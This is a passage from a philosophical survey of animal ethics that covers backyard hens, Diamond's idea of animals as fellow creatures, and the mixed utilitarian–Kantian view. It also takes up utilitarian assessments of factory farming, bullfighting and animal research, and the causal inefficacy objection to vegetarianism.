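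Milburn and Fischer also explore a narrower position, based on Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka's idea that domesticated animals are members of our communities. On this position, there is a presumption against eating the corpse of a domesticated animal, as there is against eating a dead neighbour. It would rule out eating the ham and the lamb, but not a wild deer killed by the same car.

### Eggs from rescued hens

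Fischer and Milburn (2019), in *In Defence of Backyard Chickens*, argue that even someone who accepts Regan's rights view may keep hens and eat their eggs. The keeper they describe gives the hens a safe home, medical care and a retirement when they stop laying. The hens do not usually seem to mind losing the eggs. If the eggs do belong to the hens, Fischer and Milburn suggest thinking of them as a kind of rent. Their view does not allow the keeper to kill a hen for meat, even one who has already lived longer and better than she would have on a farm.

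Whether the hens are victims depends partly on where they come from. Hatcheries that breed laying hens usually kill the male chicks, so buying from them supports a harmful business. Fischer and Milburn think that someone who wants to rescue chicks may still buy them. They compare her to Marie-Thérèse Coincoin, who was born into slavery in eighteenth-century Louisiana and later bought her own children to free them. But they think it is generally better to adopt hens from a rescue centre, which gives the hatchery no money.

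Laying can also injure a hen. PETA, the American animal rights organisation, advises keepers to consider a contraceptive implant for hens who are especially prone to reproductive disease. A keeper who refuses the implant because she wants the eggs makes her hen worse off, and a utilitarian will condemn this. Using the hen for eggs is harmless only if the keeper would give them up whenever laying hurt the hen.

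PETA objects to taking eggs even from thriving hens, because it holds that taking something from an animal to eat, wear or use is always speciesist, whether or not we rescued the animal. But speciesism normally means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species, so if a hen has no interest in an egg, taking it is not speciesist in that sense. We don't apply a stricter standard to humans, since a barber who stuffs a cushion with a customer's cut hair does the customer no wrong. Fischer and Milburn add that sanctuaries routinely feed eggs to other animals. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why people eating the eggs is not.

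### Animals that cannot suffer

Suppose breeders produced a chicken that could not feel pain. Factory farming would still harm it, because it could feel fear, boredom and frustration, and killing it would take away any future pleasures. The breeders would also have to remove its distress, so that the chicken was mildly content in a crate.

If such a bird had no better life open to it, the farm would not have made it worse off. A utilitarian would greatly prefer it to the miserable birds that farms keep now, but might still prefer ordinary chickens with good lives. If a crated bird enjoys one unit of welfare and a bird in a meadow enjoys ten, the crates produce more total welfare only if they hold more than ten birds for every bird in the meadow.

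A critic will say that the breeders should have changed the farm to suit the chicken, but it is hard to identify the chicken they wronged, since this one would not have existed otherwise. The difficulty grows if the breeders produce a bird with no experiences at all. It would not meet Regan's test of being a subject-of-a-life, so his theory would give no clear reason to protect it. Yet many people would find a shed full of these birds at least as disturbing as a shed full of contented ones.

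### Does a wrong need a victim?

Utilitarians often answer all these objections by saying that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for someone. If nobody has lost anything, they say, the critic is objecting to a symbol or to her own discomfort. This reply has been right in the past. People once condemned interracial marriages as unnatural, though the couples harmed nobody, and the condemnation did great harm.

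But Singer cannot put the reply in these words, because he thinks Parfit's second woman acted wrongly by not waiting to conceive, even though this left no one worse off. Someone who holds the total view must say instead that an act is wrong only if an alternative would have produced more welfare. By this standard, eating the lamb is still permissible unless there is a better use for the meat, while filling crates with mildly contented chickens may be wrong.

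This amendment weakens the reply. If an act can be wrong without having a victim, the utilitarian has to show both that nobody has lost anything and that only a shortfall in welfare can make a victimless act wrong. Višak, who holds the prior-existence view, can keep the original wording, but she then has trouble explaining why it is wrong to create a miserable animal.

### Diamond on eating our dead

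Diamond (1978), in *Eating Meat and Eating People*, thought that Singer and Regan were wrong to start by asking why we do not kill people for food. She pointed out that we also do not eat our amputated limbs or our dead, even people killed by lightning whose flesh might be excellent. Except in extreme need or special rituals, we do not regard a person as something to eat.

Our objection to killing cannot explain why we do not eat people who are already dead. Diamond thought that distress could not explain it either. Stamping on a man's toe is wrong because it hurts him. People would certainly suffer if they thought that others might eat them after death, but they would suffer because of what it is to eat a dead person.

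Diamond argued that practices such as not eating our dead help to form our idea of a human being. We give babies names, and we hold a funeral for a child two days old but not for a puppy, although the child's abilities do not explain the difference. We learn the difference between people and animals partly by sitting at a table where people eat animals. Diamond concluded that arguments from interests and capacities leave out what makes eating people unthinkable. A vegetarian who says that eating meat is like eating human flesh, but who would eat a cow struck by lightning, has to say that only squeamishness stops us from eating our dead.

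Diamond, a vegetarian, looked for a reason not to eat animals in the idea of a fellow creature, a being that shares our mortal life on earth and that we may pity or seek out as company. People who put out food for birds in winter already respond to animals in this way, and a poem or an image can make them uneasy about eating meat. She compared this with George Orwell's experience in the Spanish Civil War, when he could not shoot an enemy soldier who was running while holding up his trousers. The man had ceased to be a "Fascist" to him and become "visibly a fellow-creature," though another soldier might have understood this and still fired.

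Diamond did not claim this shows that eating animals is wrong. She wrote that people who see animals as fellow creatures very often eat them, but think they must hunt them fairly or raise them without ill-treatment. She even thought "morally wrong" was the wrong description of eating a pet. She criticized Singer's vegetarian for seeing nothing odd about eating the lamb. Seeing animals as fellow creatures does rule out keeping chickens in crates, because people who treat an animal as only a stage in making meat no longer see it as a creature.

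A utilitarian can agree with Diamond about where our horror at eating the dead comes from and still think the horror matters only because it makes people suffer. But the utilitarian must then accept that someone who secretly ate a dead stranger with no family would do nothing wrong.

In *Our Fellow Creatures*, McMahan (2005) rejects the idea that sharing a distinctively human form of life gives people a higher moral status than any animal. He defends moral individualism, the view that how we should treat a being depends on its own characteristics. On this view, our practice of naming babies shows what they mean to us, not what we owe them.

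Diamond foresaw a related objection, that people in a slave society also learn from daily life who the slaves and masters are. She replied that slaveholders never quite stopped seeing slaves as human. If a neighbour freed his slaves on his deathbed, a slaveholder might think him foolish, but if he freed his cows, the slaveholder would think him mad. This may be true of the slave societies we know about, but if a society suppressed that recognition, Diamond would have no shared response to appeal to, while McMahan could still point to what the slaves were like. *Fellow Creatures in Diamond's Moral Philosophy* considers a similar charge, that her approach is quietist, meaning it leaves the world as it is.

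### A dog and a flock of sheep

A good explanation of what is wrong with harmless use should not condemn every decent relationship between people and animals. Most people think it is fine to live with a well-loved dog, or to keep sheep for their wool if nobody hurts or kills them. Many domestic sheep need shearing anyway, because their fleece keeps growing.

Regan thinks using an animal without harming it is wrong when it is disrespectful, which means treating the animal merely as a resource. On this view, a woman may enjoy her dog's company as long as she also cares about the dog for its own sake. Fischer and Milburn think the same reasoning could allow someone to take wool and manure from rescued sheep, but not meat or hides. Milk would be extremely tricky, because getting it involves making the ewe pregnant and taking away her lamb.

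Regan's account makes a good deal depend on the keeper's attitude. Suppose two flocks live equally well, one with a farmer who is fond of his sheep and the other with a farmer who cares only about the wool. On this account, the second farmer may be wronging his sheep even though his indifference does them no harm. The obvious difference between the farmers is what each would do if the price of wool collapsed, and a utilitarian can describe that as a risk of harm without mentioning disrespect.

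Francione's explanation is that the animal is owned. If animals have a right not to be property, it seems wrong to buy a dog, however good its new home. Fischer and Milburn describe a dispute about whether animals have this right. Alasdair Cochrane argues that animals have no interest in not being property, and so no right not to be owned. Jason Wyckoff and Friederike Schmitz reply that animals have an interest in not belonging to a system in which people can own them, even if a particular owner does them no harm. This reply is plausible, but it implies that ownership is objectionable because of what it exposes animals to.

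Fischer and Milburn also question whether paying for an animal always treats it as property. Someone who pays an innocent prisoner's bail has not bought the prisoner, and someone who pays for a chick in order to free it may not have bought the chick in any sense that matters. A defender of Francione's view could accept life with a dog if the law made the human a guardian, without the power to sell or destroy the animal. But an objection to ownership cannot show that eating roadkill is wrong, since a person can eat a wild deer that no one ever owned.

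Diamond's account fits the dog best. We name a pet, let it into the house and talk to it, and so give it "some part of the character of a person." The account also leaves room for keeping sheep. Abolitionists will find it too lenient, because Diamond distinguishes a friend who raises, shoots and butchers his own pigs from a shopper who buys chicken breasts in a supermarket, and she does not say that the friend should stop.

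### Fair use and exploitation without harm

Some writers think it is a mistake to treat all uses of animals alike. An essay in The Point contests Francione's claim that an animal must be either a person or a thing, with "no third choice." Its author thinks we too readily imagine use as being like eating, which destroys what we use. The ancient philosopher Porphyry, who wrote a defence of vegetarianism, distinguished shearing sheep and yoking oxen from killing animals for food, and thought we owe justice above all to the animals who work and live with us. Henry Salt called them our "fellow-workers." Mary Midgley argued that domestication could hardly have succeeded if people had regarded their animals as machines, because the animals became tame by forming bonds with the individuals who tamed them.

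If use can be fair, it can also be unfair without doing harm. Suppose a man finds a starving donkey, takes it home and works it ten hours a day on just enough feed to keep it going. The donkey is better off than if he had left it to starve, but he takes nearly all the benefit. A traveller who finds a man dying of thirst and sells him a glass of water in exchange for his house does the same. On one common account, exploitation is taking an unfair share of the benefit in this way, so the exploited party can still gain.

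A utilitarian will also criticise the donkey's owner, because a little more rest and feed would help the donkey a great deal and burden him only slightly. But she will judge a neighbour who walked past the starving donkey at least as harshly, because he did even less good. Many people feel that the owner owes the donkey something the neighbour does not, just because he uses it.

### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

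This feeling is a problem for a popular compromise between Regan and Singer. Robert Nozick described it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people," without adopting it himself. On this view, we should seek the greatest total happiness of humans and animals together, but we may not sacrifice a human to benefit others. We may sacrifice an animal whenever others gain more than it loses. A scientist may therefore infect one pig to save five pigs or five people, but may not infect one person to save five.

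Much of ordinary practice resembles the mixed view. Researchers need the consent of human volunteers and may not give them a fatal disease, however useful the results. Committees that review animal experiments instead ask whether the expected benefits justify the harm. Welfare laws restrict how farmers keep and kill pigs, but no law would allow a farm that raised people for meat. David Killoren and Robert Streiffer, in a talk abstract published by TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, claim that the mixed view underlies many common beliefs about zoos, pets, research and agriculture. However, most farming only partly follows this view, because it gives animals' pain far less weight than a utilitarian would.

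Killoren and Streiffer find it plausible that using animals changes what we owe them. Most people who have considered the question think this idea is incompatible with utilitarianism about animals, which weighs everyone's welfare impartially, but Killoren and Streiffer argue that the two can be combined. They propose a Partiality Principle, which they find consistent with several of the mixed view's key commitments, and a Strengthening Principle, which they find consistent with all its main ones.

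An invented example shows how principles with these names might differ. A zookeeper can spend some money on her own elephant, relieving 10 units of suffering, or on a wild elephant, relieving 12. If using an animal gave its interests one and a half times their normal weight, she should help her own elephant (15 against 12), which departs from the impartial sum. If using an animal only strengthened the duties she already had under that sum, she should help the wild elephant. But on a day when helping her own elephant would do the most good, it would be worse for her to neglect it than for a stranger to do so. This second principle fits the donkey case, since both men ought to have helped the donkey but the owner's failure is worse. Neither principle makes it wrong to eat a thriving hen's eggs.

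Sebo (2022), in *Kantianism for humans, utilitarianism for nonhumans*, asks whether we should accept the mixed view and answers "yes and no." He rejects it as a basic theory because it joins two principles without explaining how they relate. He thinks that if we had to kill either one person or 10,000 dogs, there would be a fact about which we should do, but the theory's two halves have no common measure to settle it. Nozick's ban on sacrificing people protects the person, but it does not explain why the number of dogs makes no difference. Korsgaard would reject the division because she thinks Kant's own principles, properly developed, protect animals too.

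Sebo accepts something like the mixed view as a guide to practice. He applies the distinction between theory and decision procedure to both utilitarianism and rights theories. Utilitarians, he argues, will do better in everyday life if they respect rights, for reasons John and Sebo gave earlier. Rights theorists who let a large enough harm outweigh a right will often have to weigh harms, because modern states affect hundreds of millions of people and far more animals. In his view, both should therefore ask which norms work best for which animals.

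The answers vary because animals and our dealings with them vary. Sebo thinks that an individual human probably has much more at stake than an ant, and more interests that depend on reasoning and choice. There are about eight billion humans and quintillions of other animals, so we can hardly get to know each ant. Animals also have conflicting needs, and any road or change in climate helps some and harms others. Reducing Suffering's *I'm not speciesist, I'm just utilitarian* argues that many of the good consequentialist reasons for following strict moral rules apply only in human society.

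The result is a scale, with mice somewhere between humans and ants, and no sharp line between people and animals. Sebo would probably save one human over ten mice, but perhaps a million mice over one human. Even if we may let the million mice die to save the human, he adds, it does not follow that we may kill them to do so. He therefore still condemns the killing of animals for food, research and entertainment as we now practise it. The scale also shifts with our relationship to the animal. Sebo thinks we should treat a mouse who lives with us more as an individual than the mice we consider when making public policy. By the same reasoning, someone who keeps rescued hens owes them more personal care than she owes the sparrows in her garden, though she may still eat the eggs.

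## Whether total welfare could favour harming animals

Factory farms, bullrings and laboratories leave animals much worse off, so a utilitarian can approve of them only if others gain more than the animals lose. In 1980 Regan argued that Singer had not ruled this out even for factory farms. If factory farming ended, people who raise animals for a living would lose their work, and everyone who likes meat would lose a pleasure. By Singer's account, Regan thought it enormously complicated to decide whether the animals' suffering outweighs these losses. Regan allowed that perhaps it does, but said Singer had not even begun to show it.

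### Singer's reply

Singer admitted that he had not done all the calculations, but he thought he had begun them and that they would probably support his view. People who gave animals' interests little or no weight had developed the present methods of farming, so he thought it would be "a remarkable coincidence" if those methods produced the most pleasure and the least pain for everyone, animals included. This is a good reason to expect that some other arrangement would be better, but it could be a reformed kind of farming.

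His calculation began with how much the animals suffer. Regan accepted Singer's account of factory farming and called the details gruesome. Much of this is easier to check now that biologists have tested what farmed animals want. In Nautilus' *A Conversation with Animal Rights Pioneer Peter Singer* (2023), Singer describes experiments by Marian Stamp Dawkins on hens that had experienced both a wire cage and a grass run. The hens would peck at a button for a long time to get from the cage to the grass, but never to go back. Such tests do not show how a hen's distress compares with a person's. Singer said he does not know whether he feels pain as much as his wife, who minds the dentist less than he does, but he saw no basis for assuming that animals feel less.

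Regan had criticised Singer for calling the pleasure of eating meat trivial. Singer still thought it trivial beside a pig's interest in moving freely and having company, but he now put more weight on how little pleasure people would lose by eating something else. He agreed that his case would be weaker if meat were always delicious and vegetarian food always awful. The philosopher Philip Devine had guessed that the recipes at the back of *Animal Liberation* were an essential part of its argument, and Singer said he was right. Researchers can measure the difference in pleasure with blind tastings, and it should shrink as substitutes improve.

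Suppose a chicken lives for 42 days on a factory farm, every one of them bad, and provides eight meals. The eaters' pleasure makes up for the chicken's suffering only if each meal is enough better than a vegetarian alternative to offset about five days of that suffering (42 ÷ 8 = 5.25). Even if a chicken feels only a tenth as much as a person would in the same conditions, the extra pleasure from each meal must offset about half a day of a person's misery, and few meals are that much better than the alternative.

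Singer had not calculated what producers would lose, because he assumed that the benefits would be greater in the long run. He replied that Regan should also count the incidental gains to people. Western farms feed their animals huge amounts of grain and soybeans, which could go to hungry people who cannot outbid the farms. Singer thought this benefit alone could far outweigh the producers' losses. He added that people might have less heart disease and less stomach and colon cancer, and that animal waste would cause less pollution. But farmers who could no longer sell feed might simply grow less, and people with no money might remain hungry. The health gains would depend on what people ate instead of meat.

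Finally, Singer left all these gains aside and compared the producers' losses with the animals' suffering. The producers lose by having to give up a settled occupation, which happens only once. If factory farming will end some day, keeping it only postpones that loss, and if it never ends, animals will suffer in it forever. Singer expected a slow decline in any case, which would give the industry time to wind down.

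This is a strong answer about livelihoods. Postponing the change might reduce the losses, for example if good substitutes for meat arrived in ten years, but at the 2024 rate slaughterhouses would kill almost 880 billion land animals in the meantime. The argument is weaker for people who prefer meat, because they lose a little pleasure at every meal for as long as that preference lasts. Singer therefore still needs his claim that the difference in pleasure is small.

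Regan was right that Singer had not completed the utilitarian calculation, but only very odd estimates of the harms and benefits would favour factory farming. Even Ben Davies, a philosopher who thinks defenders of animals should not be utilitarians, says that utilitarians should clearly condemn many current practices in industrial farming. His doubts concern other ways of harming animals.

### A bullfight for ten million people

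Davies (2016), in *Utilitarianism and Animal Cruelty*, argues that utilitarians oppose eating meat only because it is an inefficient way to produce pleasure. An animal provides a limited number of meals, so farmers must make more animals suffer to feed more people. Leather is more efficient because someone can wear a pair of shoes every day for years and then pass them on to a friend, and a manufacturer may later recycle the leather. Davies does not know whether this use outweighs the harm to the animal, but he finds the answer much less obvious than for meat. He grants that leather is harder to defend when good shoes can be made from other materials.

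Bullfighting is harder for the utilitarian, because any number of people can enjoy a broadcast of the same fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bull suffers 1,000 units of pain in a fight, and that each spectator enjoys the fight 0.01 units more than the football match they would otherwise have watched. With 10,000 spectators in an arena, people gain 100 units and the bull loses 1,000, so the fight does more harm than good. At 100,000 spectators, the gains and losses are equal. If ten million people watch on television, they gain 100,000 units while the bull still loses 1,000, a net gain of 99,000. Singer's answer about sadists, that their victims lose far more than the sadists gain, therefore fails once the audience is large enough.

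A utilitarian can reply that the fight must produce more welfare than the best alternative, which need not be football. Broadcasters can show a recorded fight repeatedly to any number of people, so the technology that enlarges the audience also reduces the need for new fights. Fans might insist on live ones, but children who grew up without bullfighting would probably enjoy other things about as much. The fans' loss would then fade within a generation, much like the producers' loss in Singer's reply to Regan, whereas bulls would suffer every season if the fights continued.

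Another reply is that the total should include the distress of people who hate bullfighting. Davies doubts that this would change the result, because most of them would avoid watching or thinking about the fights, while the fans would watch. He may underestimate how much it upsets people just to know that a fight is taking place. But a utilitarian who counts this distress must also count the anger of fans when the government bans their sport, and the bull's safety would then depend on which group had the stronger feelings.

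The best reply is that watching cruelty for fun may make people crueller. This harm grows with the audience, as the pleasure does. If each of the ten million viewers went on to cause 0.01 units of extra harm to other animals or people, that harm would cancel the spectators' whole gain and leave only the bull's pain. Because such a small effect on each viewer is enough to outweigh the pleasure, national lawmakers have reason to adopt a firm rule against cruel entertainment. But a small effect is hard to detect, and an opponent could claim with about as little evidence that watching a bullfight makes people gentler.

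These replies give a utilitarian good reasons to ban real bullfights, though the argument for a ban would be stronger if she could measure the effect on viewers. She would still have to say that the fight is right in an imaginary case where a recording would not satisfy the enormous audience and nobody becomes crueller. She would have to say the same if the victim were a human being, so the example adds little to Regan's objection that utilitarians will sacrifice anyone for a large enough total. It does illustrate that trivial pleasures can add up to a large total when enough people share them.

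### The pleasure of being superior

Davies also thinks utilitarians overlook some of the benefits people get from using animals. He borrows the form of his argument from the philosopher Nathaniel Coleman, who questioned whether utilitarians can condemn racialised slavery as easily as they suppose. Coleman pointed out that slavery gave white people security, superior status and sometimes enjoyment of the slaves' misery, and that even white people who owned no slaves gained status from it. Davies stresses that he is not comparing the condition of slaves with that of animals.

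Animal industries also give their workers security, and a few of those workers may enjoy hurting animals. A real leather bag carries a prestige that an imitation lacks, and some hunters would not enjoy riding with hounds if there were no fox. Davies thinks nearly everyone may take comfort in belonging to a class of beings that nobody may treat like cattle. A passenger who complains that the railway company packed people in "like cattle" relies on this distinction between people and animals. Campaigners who say that animals are our equals upset people by attacking the distinction, and the animals get no comfort in return because they do not know that anyone is on their side.

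Classical utilitarians cannot ignore such pleasures for being selfish or irrational, since they count every pleasure by how good it feels. Davies mentions the philosopher Fred Feldman's suggestion that undeserved or inappropriate pleasures might count for less. A utilitarian who adopted it would no longer count all pleasures alike. Even then, Davies notes, the total might still favour some use of animals.

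She has better replies that don't require changing the theory. If one person gains status from a leather bag, other people lose some by comparison, so a ban on leather might leave the total almost unchanged. A rare watch could also provide the same status. Unlike status, the comfort of being human is something all of us can share, but it hardly seems to depend on factory farms, since people who are kind to their dogs do not usually feel less human for it.

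Davies concedes that animals suffer on such a scale that these pleasures are fairly unlikely to outweigh it today, though he is not sure this is easy to estimate. He worries more about a refined system that would harm fewer animals and give people the same satisfactions. He does not expect his argument to convert committed utilitarians, and Singer, who distrusts convictions about particular cases, would not regard it as a refutation. Davies is addressing people who became utilitarians because they care about animals, and he thinks they should look for a different theory.

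### Monkeys and Parkinson's disease

Utilitarians have far more reason to accept harm to animals in medicine, where the people who gain may be very ill. In a 2006 BBC documentary, the Oxford neurosurgeon Tipu Aziz told Singer that he had induced Parkinson's symptoms in monkeys, and that work on about 100 of them had helped 40,000 patients. Singer answered that on those facts "clearly I would have to agree that was a justifiable experiment," provided there was no other way to get the knowledge.

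Newspapers reported that Singer had changed his mind, and some activists were furious. Francione quoted the exchange in Abolitionist Approach's *Peter Singer Supports Vivisection* (2006) and asked in the title why readers were surprised. The question was fair, since Singer had always judged experiments by their consequences. Singer denied that he had changed his mind, and Neale (2006) reports in *Peter Singer* that he said he had not studied Aziz's work enough to say whether it met the condition.

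Singer proposes a test for experimenters who say the benefits justify the harm. They should ask whether they would do the same experiment on human beings at a similar mental level, such as people born with irreversible brain damage. In letters quoted by Inside Higher Ed, Singer wrote that if Aziz would not do so, his willingness to use monkeys shows a prejudice in favour of our own species. Singer meant the test to expose bias, not to recommend experiments on disabled people.

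The test is useful but imperfect. A scientist might refuse to use a brain-damaged person because the family would grieve and other patients would be afraid to enter hospitals. An unbiased utilitarian would count these effects. Singer can answer by supposing that the person has no family and that nobody will find out. Most scientists would still refuse, and they would then have to explain why they would use the monkey but not the person. Passing the test doesn't show that an experiment is justified, because a scientist willing to use both might be callous, and the experiment might be useless.

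Singer remains opposed to animal research as an institution. In Cosmos' *Peter Singer*, he says that justified experiments are "quite rare." Many tests are for products such as new sunscreens and cleaning agents, or for a company's rival to a medicine that already works. He once served on an animal ethics committee at Monash University, and thinks such committees approve too much because scientists trained in animal research often make up the majority. In the Nautilus interview, he accepted that COVID-19 vaccines might be another justified case, so long as researchers use few animals and minimize their suffering.

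### How often animal research helps patients

Aziz described a success, but a utilitarian must also count the animals in projects that failed. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation*, combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 human diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested on animals at least ten years earlier, half had reached some study in people, 40 per cent had reached a randomised trial, and 5 per cent had won approval. The approval rate was 20 per cent for cancer, though the sample included only 15 cancer treatments, and 1 per cent for diseases of the circulation, including stroke. None of the 16 treatments for mental disorders had won approval.

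Ineichen and colleagues also report an 86 per cent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. The figure compares the share of positive results in clinical studies with the share in animal studies, for 62 treatments that scientists had tested on animals at least five times, so it does not mean that an animal study is right 86 times in 100. Across all studies of those treatments, 79 per cent of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62 per cent of the clinical studies and 50 per cent of the randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that poor design made the treatments look better than they were, both in animals and in early trials. For example, scientists often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, though most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses.

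The 5 per cent figure could understate or overstate how useful animal research is. Sueur (2026), in *The 5% Problem*, points out that a treatment may fail to win approval for reasons unrelated to the animal study, such as a company running out of money or being unable to manufacture it. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge stressed, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to analysis of animal research and approval of therapies*, that animal research can also reveal how a disease works and so lead to a treatment much later. But Ineichen and colleagues warn that scientists may be more likely to write such reviews in fields that have already had some success, so the true rate may be lower.

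Sueur favours replacing animals with methods such as human cells and miniature tissues grown in the laboratory. He argues that better design will not rescue animal research, because more rigorous animal studies find smaller effects. But treatments usually do less for people than for animals in early studies, so a smaller and more accurate result in animals might better predict what will happen in people. His observation that defenders of animal research have become cautious is better supported. Among 86 works that cite the 2024 analysis, he counts ten that defend the use of animals, none of which defends present practice without conditions.

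Animal research could increase total welfare even if few projects succeed. Aziz's figures come to 400 patients helped for each monkey used. Suppose, for illustration, that only one project in 20 succeeds and that each uses 100 monkeys. Scientists would then use 2,000 monkeys to help 40,000 patients, or 20 patients for each monkey. If the treatment gave each patient years of relief from a crippling disease, many utilitarians would still approve.

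Utilitarians should, however, credit the monkey experiments only with benefits that would not have happened without them. If scientists could have found the same treatment without animals five years later, the experiments helped only the patients who would have gone untreated in those five years. Singer asks what we would have discovered if we had spent the money for animal research on other methods, and admits that it is hard to know. Some animal experiments made no difference to the decision to try a treatment on people. Ineichen and colleagues found 49 treatments, 31 per cent of those with a clinical trial, for which the first published animal study came after the first trial in people.

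According to The Hastings Center's *Using Monkeys to Understand and Cure Parkinson Disease*, rats respond to some drugs that do nothing for Parkinson's patients, and researchers saw no harm in rats from MPTP, a compound later found to destroy, in both humans and monkeys, the brain cells that the disease attacks. Monkeys were therefore the better guide, but they are also more likely than rats to suffer as we would. Singer makes this point about Harry Harlow, a psychologist who took infant monkeys from their mothers to learn about depression in children. The experiments could teach us about children only if the monkeys suffered much as children do.

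### Knowledge we may have to do without

Regan held that benefits to others count morally only if nobody's rights have been violated, so helping 40,000 patients cannot justify harming 100 monkeys, or even one. He did not think scientists could use animals even if they had looked conscientiously for another method and found none, because an animal's value does not disappear when we fail to find an alternative. If this means there are things we cannot learn, he wrote, "then so be it." We already accept such limits when we refuse to experiment on human beings without their consent.

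Regan denied that this was anti-scientific, and challenged scientists to find methods that violate nobody's rights. He also argued that companies that test new products on animals force them to bear risks so that people can reduce the risks of their own voluntary choices. This is a good objection to testing a new sunscreen on animals, but a weaker one to research on Parkinson's disease, which nobody chooses to have. Against that research, Regan has to rely on the animals' rights themselves.

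Shehryar's *Can Animal Experimentation Be Justified?* reports the philosopher Carl Cohen's opposing claim that we have a strong obligation to experiment on animals to relieve human suffering and lengthen human lives. A utilitarian agrees with Cohen that abandoning an experiment that would have cured patients is a real loss, but she will not accept the obligation until she has counted the animals' suffering equally and compared the other ways of finding a cure. On present evidence she should oppose a great deal of animal research and support a small part of it. She might have to support more if animal studies became much better guides to human disease, or none if human cells and tissues became better guides.

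## Whether one person's refusal to buy animal products changes anything

Unlike a scientist who infects a monkey, a shopper who buys a chicken does not know which animal suffers because of her decision. The bird is already dead, and the farmers who raise the next ones will never hear of her. Even if utilitarians are right that factory farming does far more harm than good, a purchase that has no effect on how many animals farmers raise adds nothing to that harm, and the meal still gives the shopper some pleasure. If her purchase has no such effect, a utilitarian seems to have no reason to refuse the chicken, and perhaps a small reason to buy it. Philosophers call this the causal inefficacy objection.

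Soon after he published *Animal Liberation*, Singer faced the objection that one person's refusal to buy animal products changes nothing. He had claimed that each vegetarian reduces demand for these products and therefore the number of animals that farmers breed. Several philosophers, including R. G. Frey and Peter Wenz, replied that the loss of one customer among millions is too small to matter. Wenz wrote that there are "thresholds beneath which an alteration in demand has absolutely no effect." In 1980 Singer conceded that he had misstated his argument.

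### A small chance of sparing many birds

Singer pointed out that if there are thresholds, some number of vegetarians must be enough to cross one. He supposed, as an example, that for every 10,000 vegetarians there is one fewer chicken unit housing 20,000 birds. Such a unit raises several flocks a year, which is presumably why he put the number spared at 100,000. Someone who becomes a vegetarian doesn't know how close demand is to the threshold, so she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking demand below it. Singer argued that a utilitarian should value a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 100,000 birds as much as the certainty of sparing ten.

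If *p* is the chance that a purchase triggers a change in production, and *N* is the number of animals in that change, the expected effect of the purchase is *p* × *N*. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell 2022) quotes Shelly Kagan's 2011 version of the argument. A butcher does not want to run out of chickens or be left with rotting ones, so if he orders *T* chickens at a time, roughly every *T*th purchase triggers an order. A customer therefore has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* more chickens to suffer, and the expected effect is one chicken (1/*T* × *T*), whatever *T* is.

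Gaverick Matheny had reached the same result in 2002. A 2015 version of his paper "Expected Utility, Contributory Causation, and Vegetarianism", on the activist Matt Ball's website, starts with a story by the philosopher Jonathan Glover. A hundred bandits raid a village of 100 people, each of whom has a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit seems to have harmed anyone, yet all the villagers go hungry. Matheny supposes that a villager notices losses only in steps of 20 beans. Each bean taken then has a 1 in 20 chance of completing a step worth 20 beans, so a bandit who takes 100 beans should expect to do 100 beans' worth of harm, or one lunch.

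He then imagines 200 million consumers who each eat 50 animals a year, and farmers who change their output only in steps of a billion animals. One person's purchases over a year have a 1 in 20 million chance of triggering a step, so their expected effect is 50 animals (1,000,000,000 ÷ 20,000,000). Alastair Norcross, whose version Davies quotes, supposes that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer chickens a year for every 10,000 people who give up chicken, so each of them spares an expected 25 chickens a year.

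All these arguments depend on the assumption that we should judge a choice by its expected results. Some utilitarians think that only actual results make an act right or wrong, and on their view most purchases of chicken do no wrong, because most trigger nothing. But a shopper cannot know whether her purchase will trigger anything. Matheny (2002), in *Expected utility, contributory causation, and vegetarianism*, argued that utilitarians cannot use actual results to make decisions, and must use expected ones.

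Norcross also appealed to common sense, since we blame a parent who leaves a child's car seat unfastened even if an accident is very unlikely. Davies objects that the child has not consented to the risk and gains nothing from it, and that these facts largely explain our judgement. We would think differently about adults who knowingly chose a cheaper airline with fewer safety measures. Davies is right that a utilitarian cannot rely on consent in this way, but his objection does little to excuse the shopper, because chickens don't consent either.

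### Slack in the supply chain

Matheny noticed that his argument doesn't apply to a bandit who knows exactly where the thresholds are and which bean he is taking, since that bandit can steal without expecting to do harm. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that much less knowledge is enough. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 cheap paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest as fuel for his neighbour's stove. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. A customer who knows all this has almost no chance of buying the 18,001st shirt, so his purchase has almost no expected effect on how many Richard prints, whereas Kagan's reasoning implies that it should cause about one more to be printed.

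Budolfson thinks meat is like the T-shirts. Supermarkets and wholesalers always have some meat that goes out of date and ends up as pet food or animal feed, and this slack at each stage absorbs small changes in sales. An American rancher who owns his land tends to raise as many cattle as he can afford to breed and feed, and if conditions worsen, he may feed them less rather than breed fewer. Even if a shopper somehow changed the price of cattle by a cent, the size of the rancher's herd would hardly change. Budolfson compares the shopper to a voter in an election that one candidate is sure to win. Such a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote is far smaller than one divided by the number of voters.

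He draws the odd implication that factory farmers in a society of utilitarians could make it permissible to buy their meat by making their animals suffer more. They could deliberately raise and waste more animals until no single purchase had any effect. A utilitarian would have to accept that buying the meat was then permissible, though she would have every reason to campaign against the farmers.

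Budolfson is right that arithmetic alone cannot show that one purchase matters, because the chance that it does depends on how the industry works and what the shopper knows about it. But if buffers in the supply chain are large enough to make one abstainer useless, they may make a group of abstainers useless too. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) makes the general point that if using up the slack would take more abstainers than anyone can expect, the abstainers achieve nothing together either. On a consequentialist view, both the individual and the group should then do something more useful.

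### How much output falls

In *Against Inefficacy Objections*, McMullen and Halteman (2018) deny that buffers give a shopper reason to think her purchase makes no difference. If an egg company refills a warehouse only when it is nearly empty, the refill point is a threshold of the kind Singer described, and the customer whose purchase triggers a delivery triggers a large one. If a supermarket instead always throws away a fixed amount of chicken, its orders still follow its sales. Either way, knowing that there is waste does not tell the shopper how far she is from a threshold, and she has nothing like a voter's polls and past results to help her estimate it.

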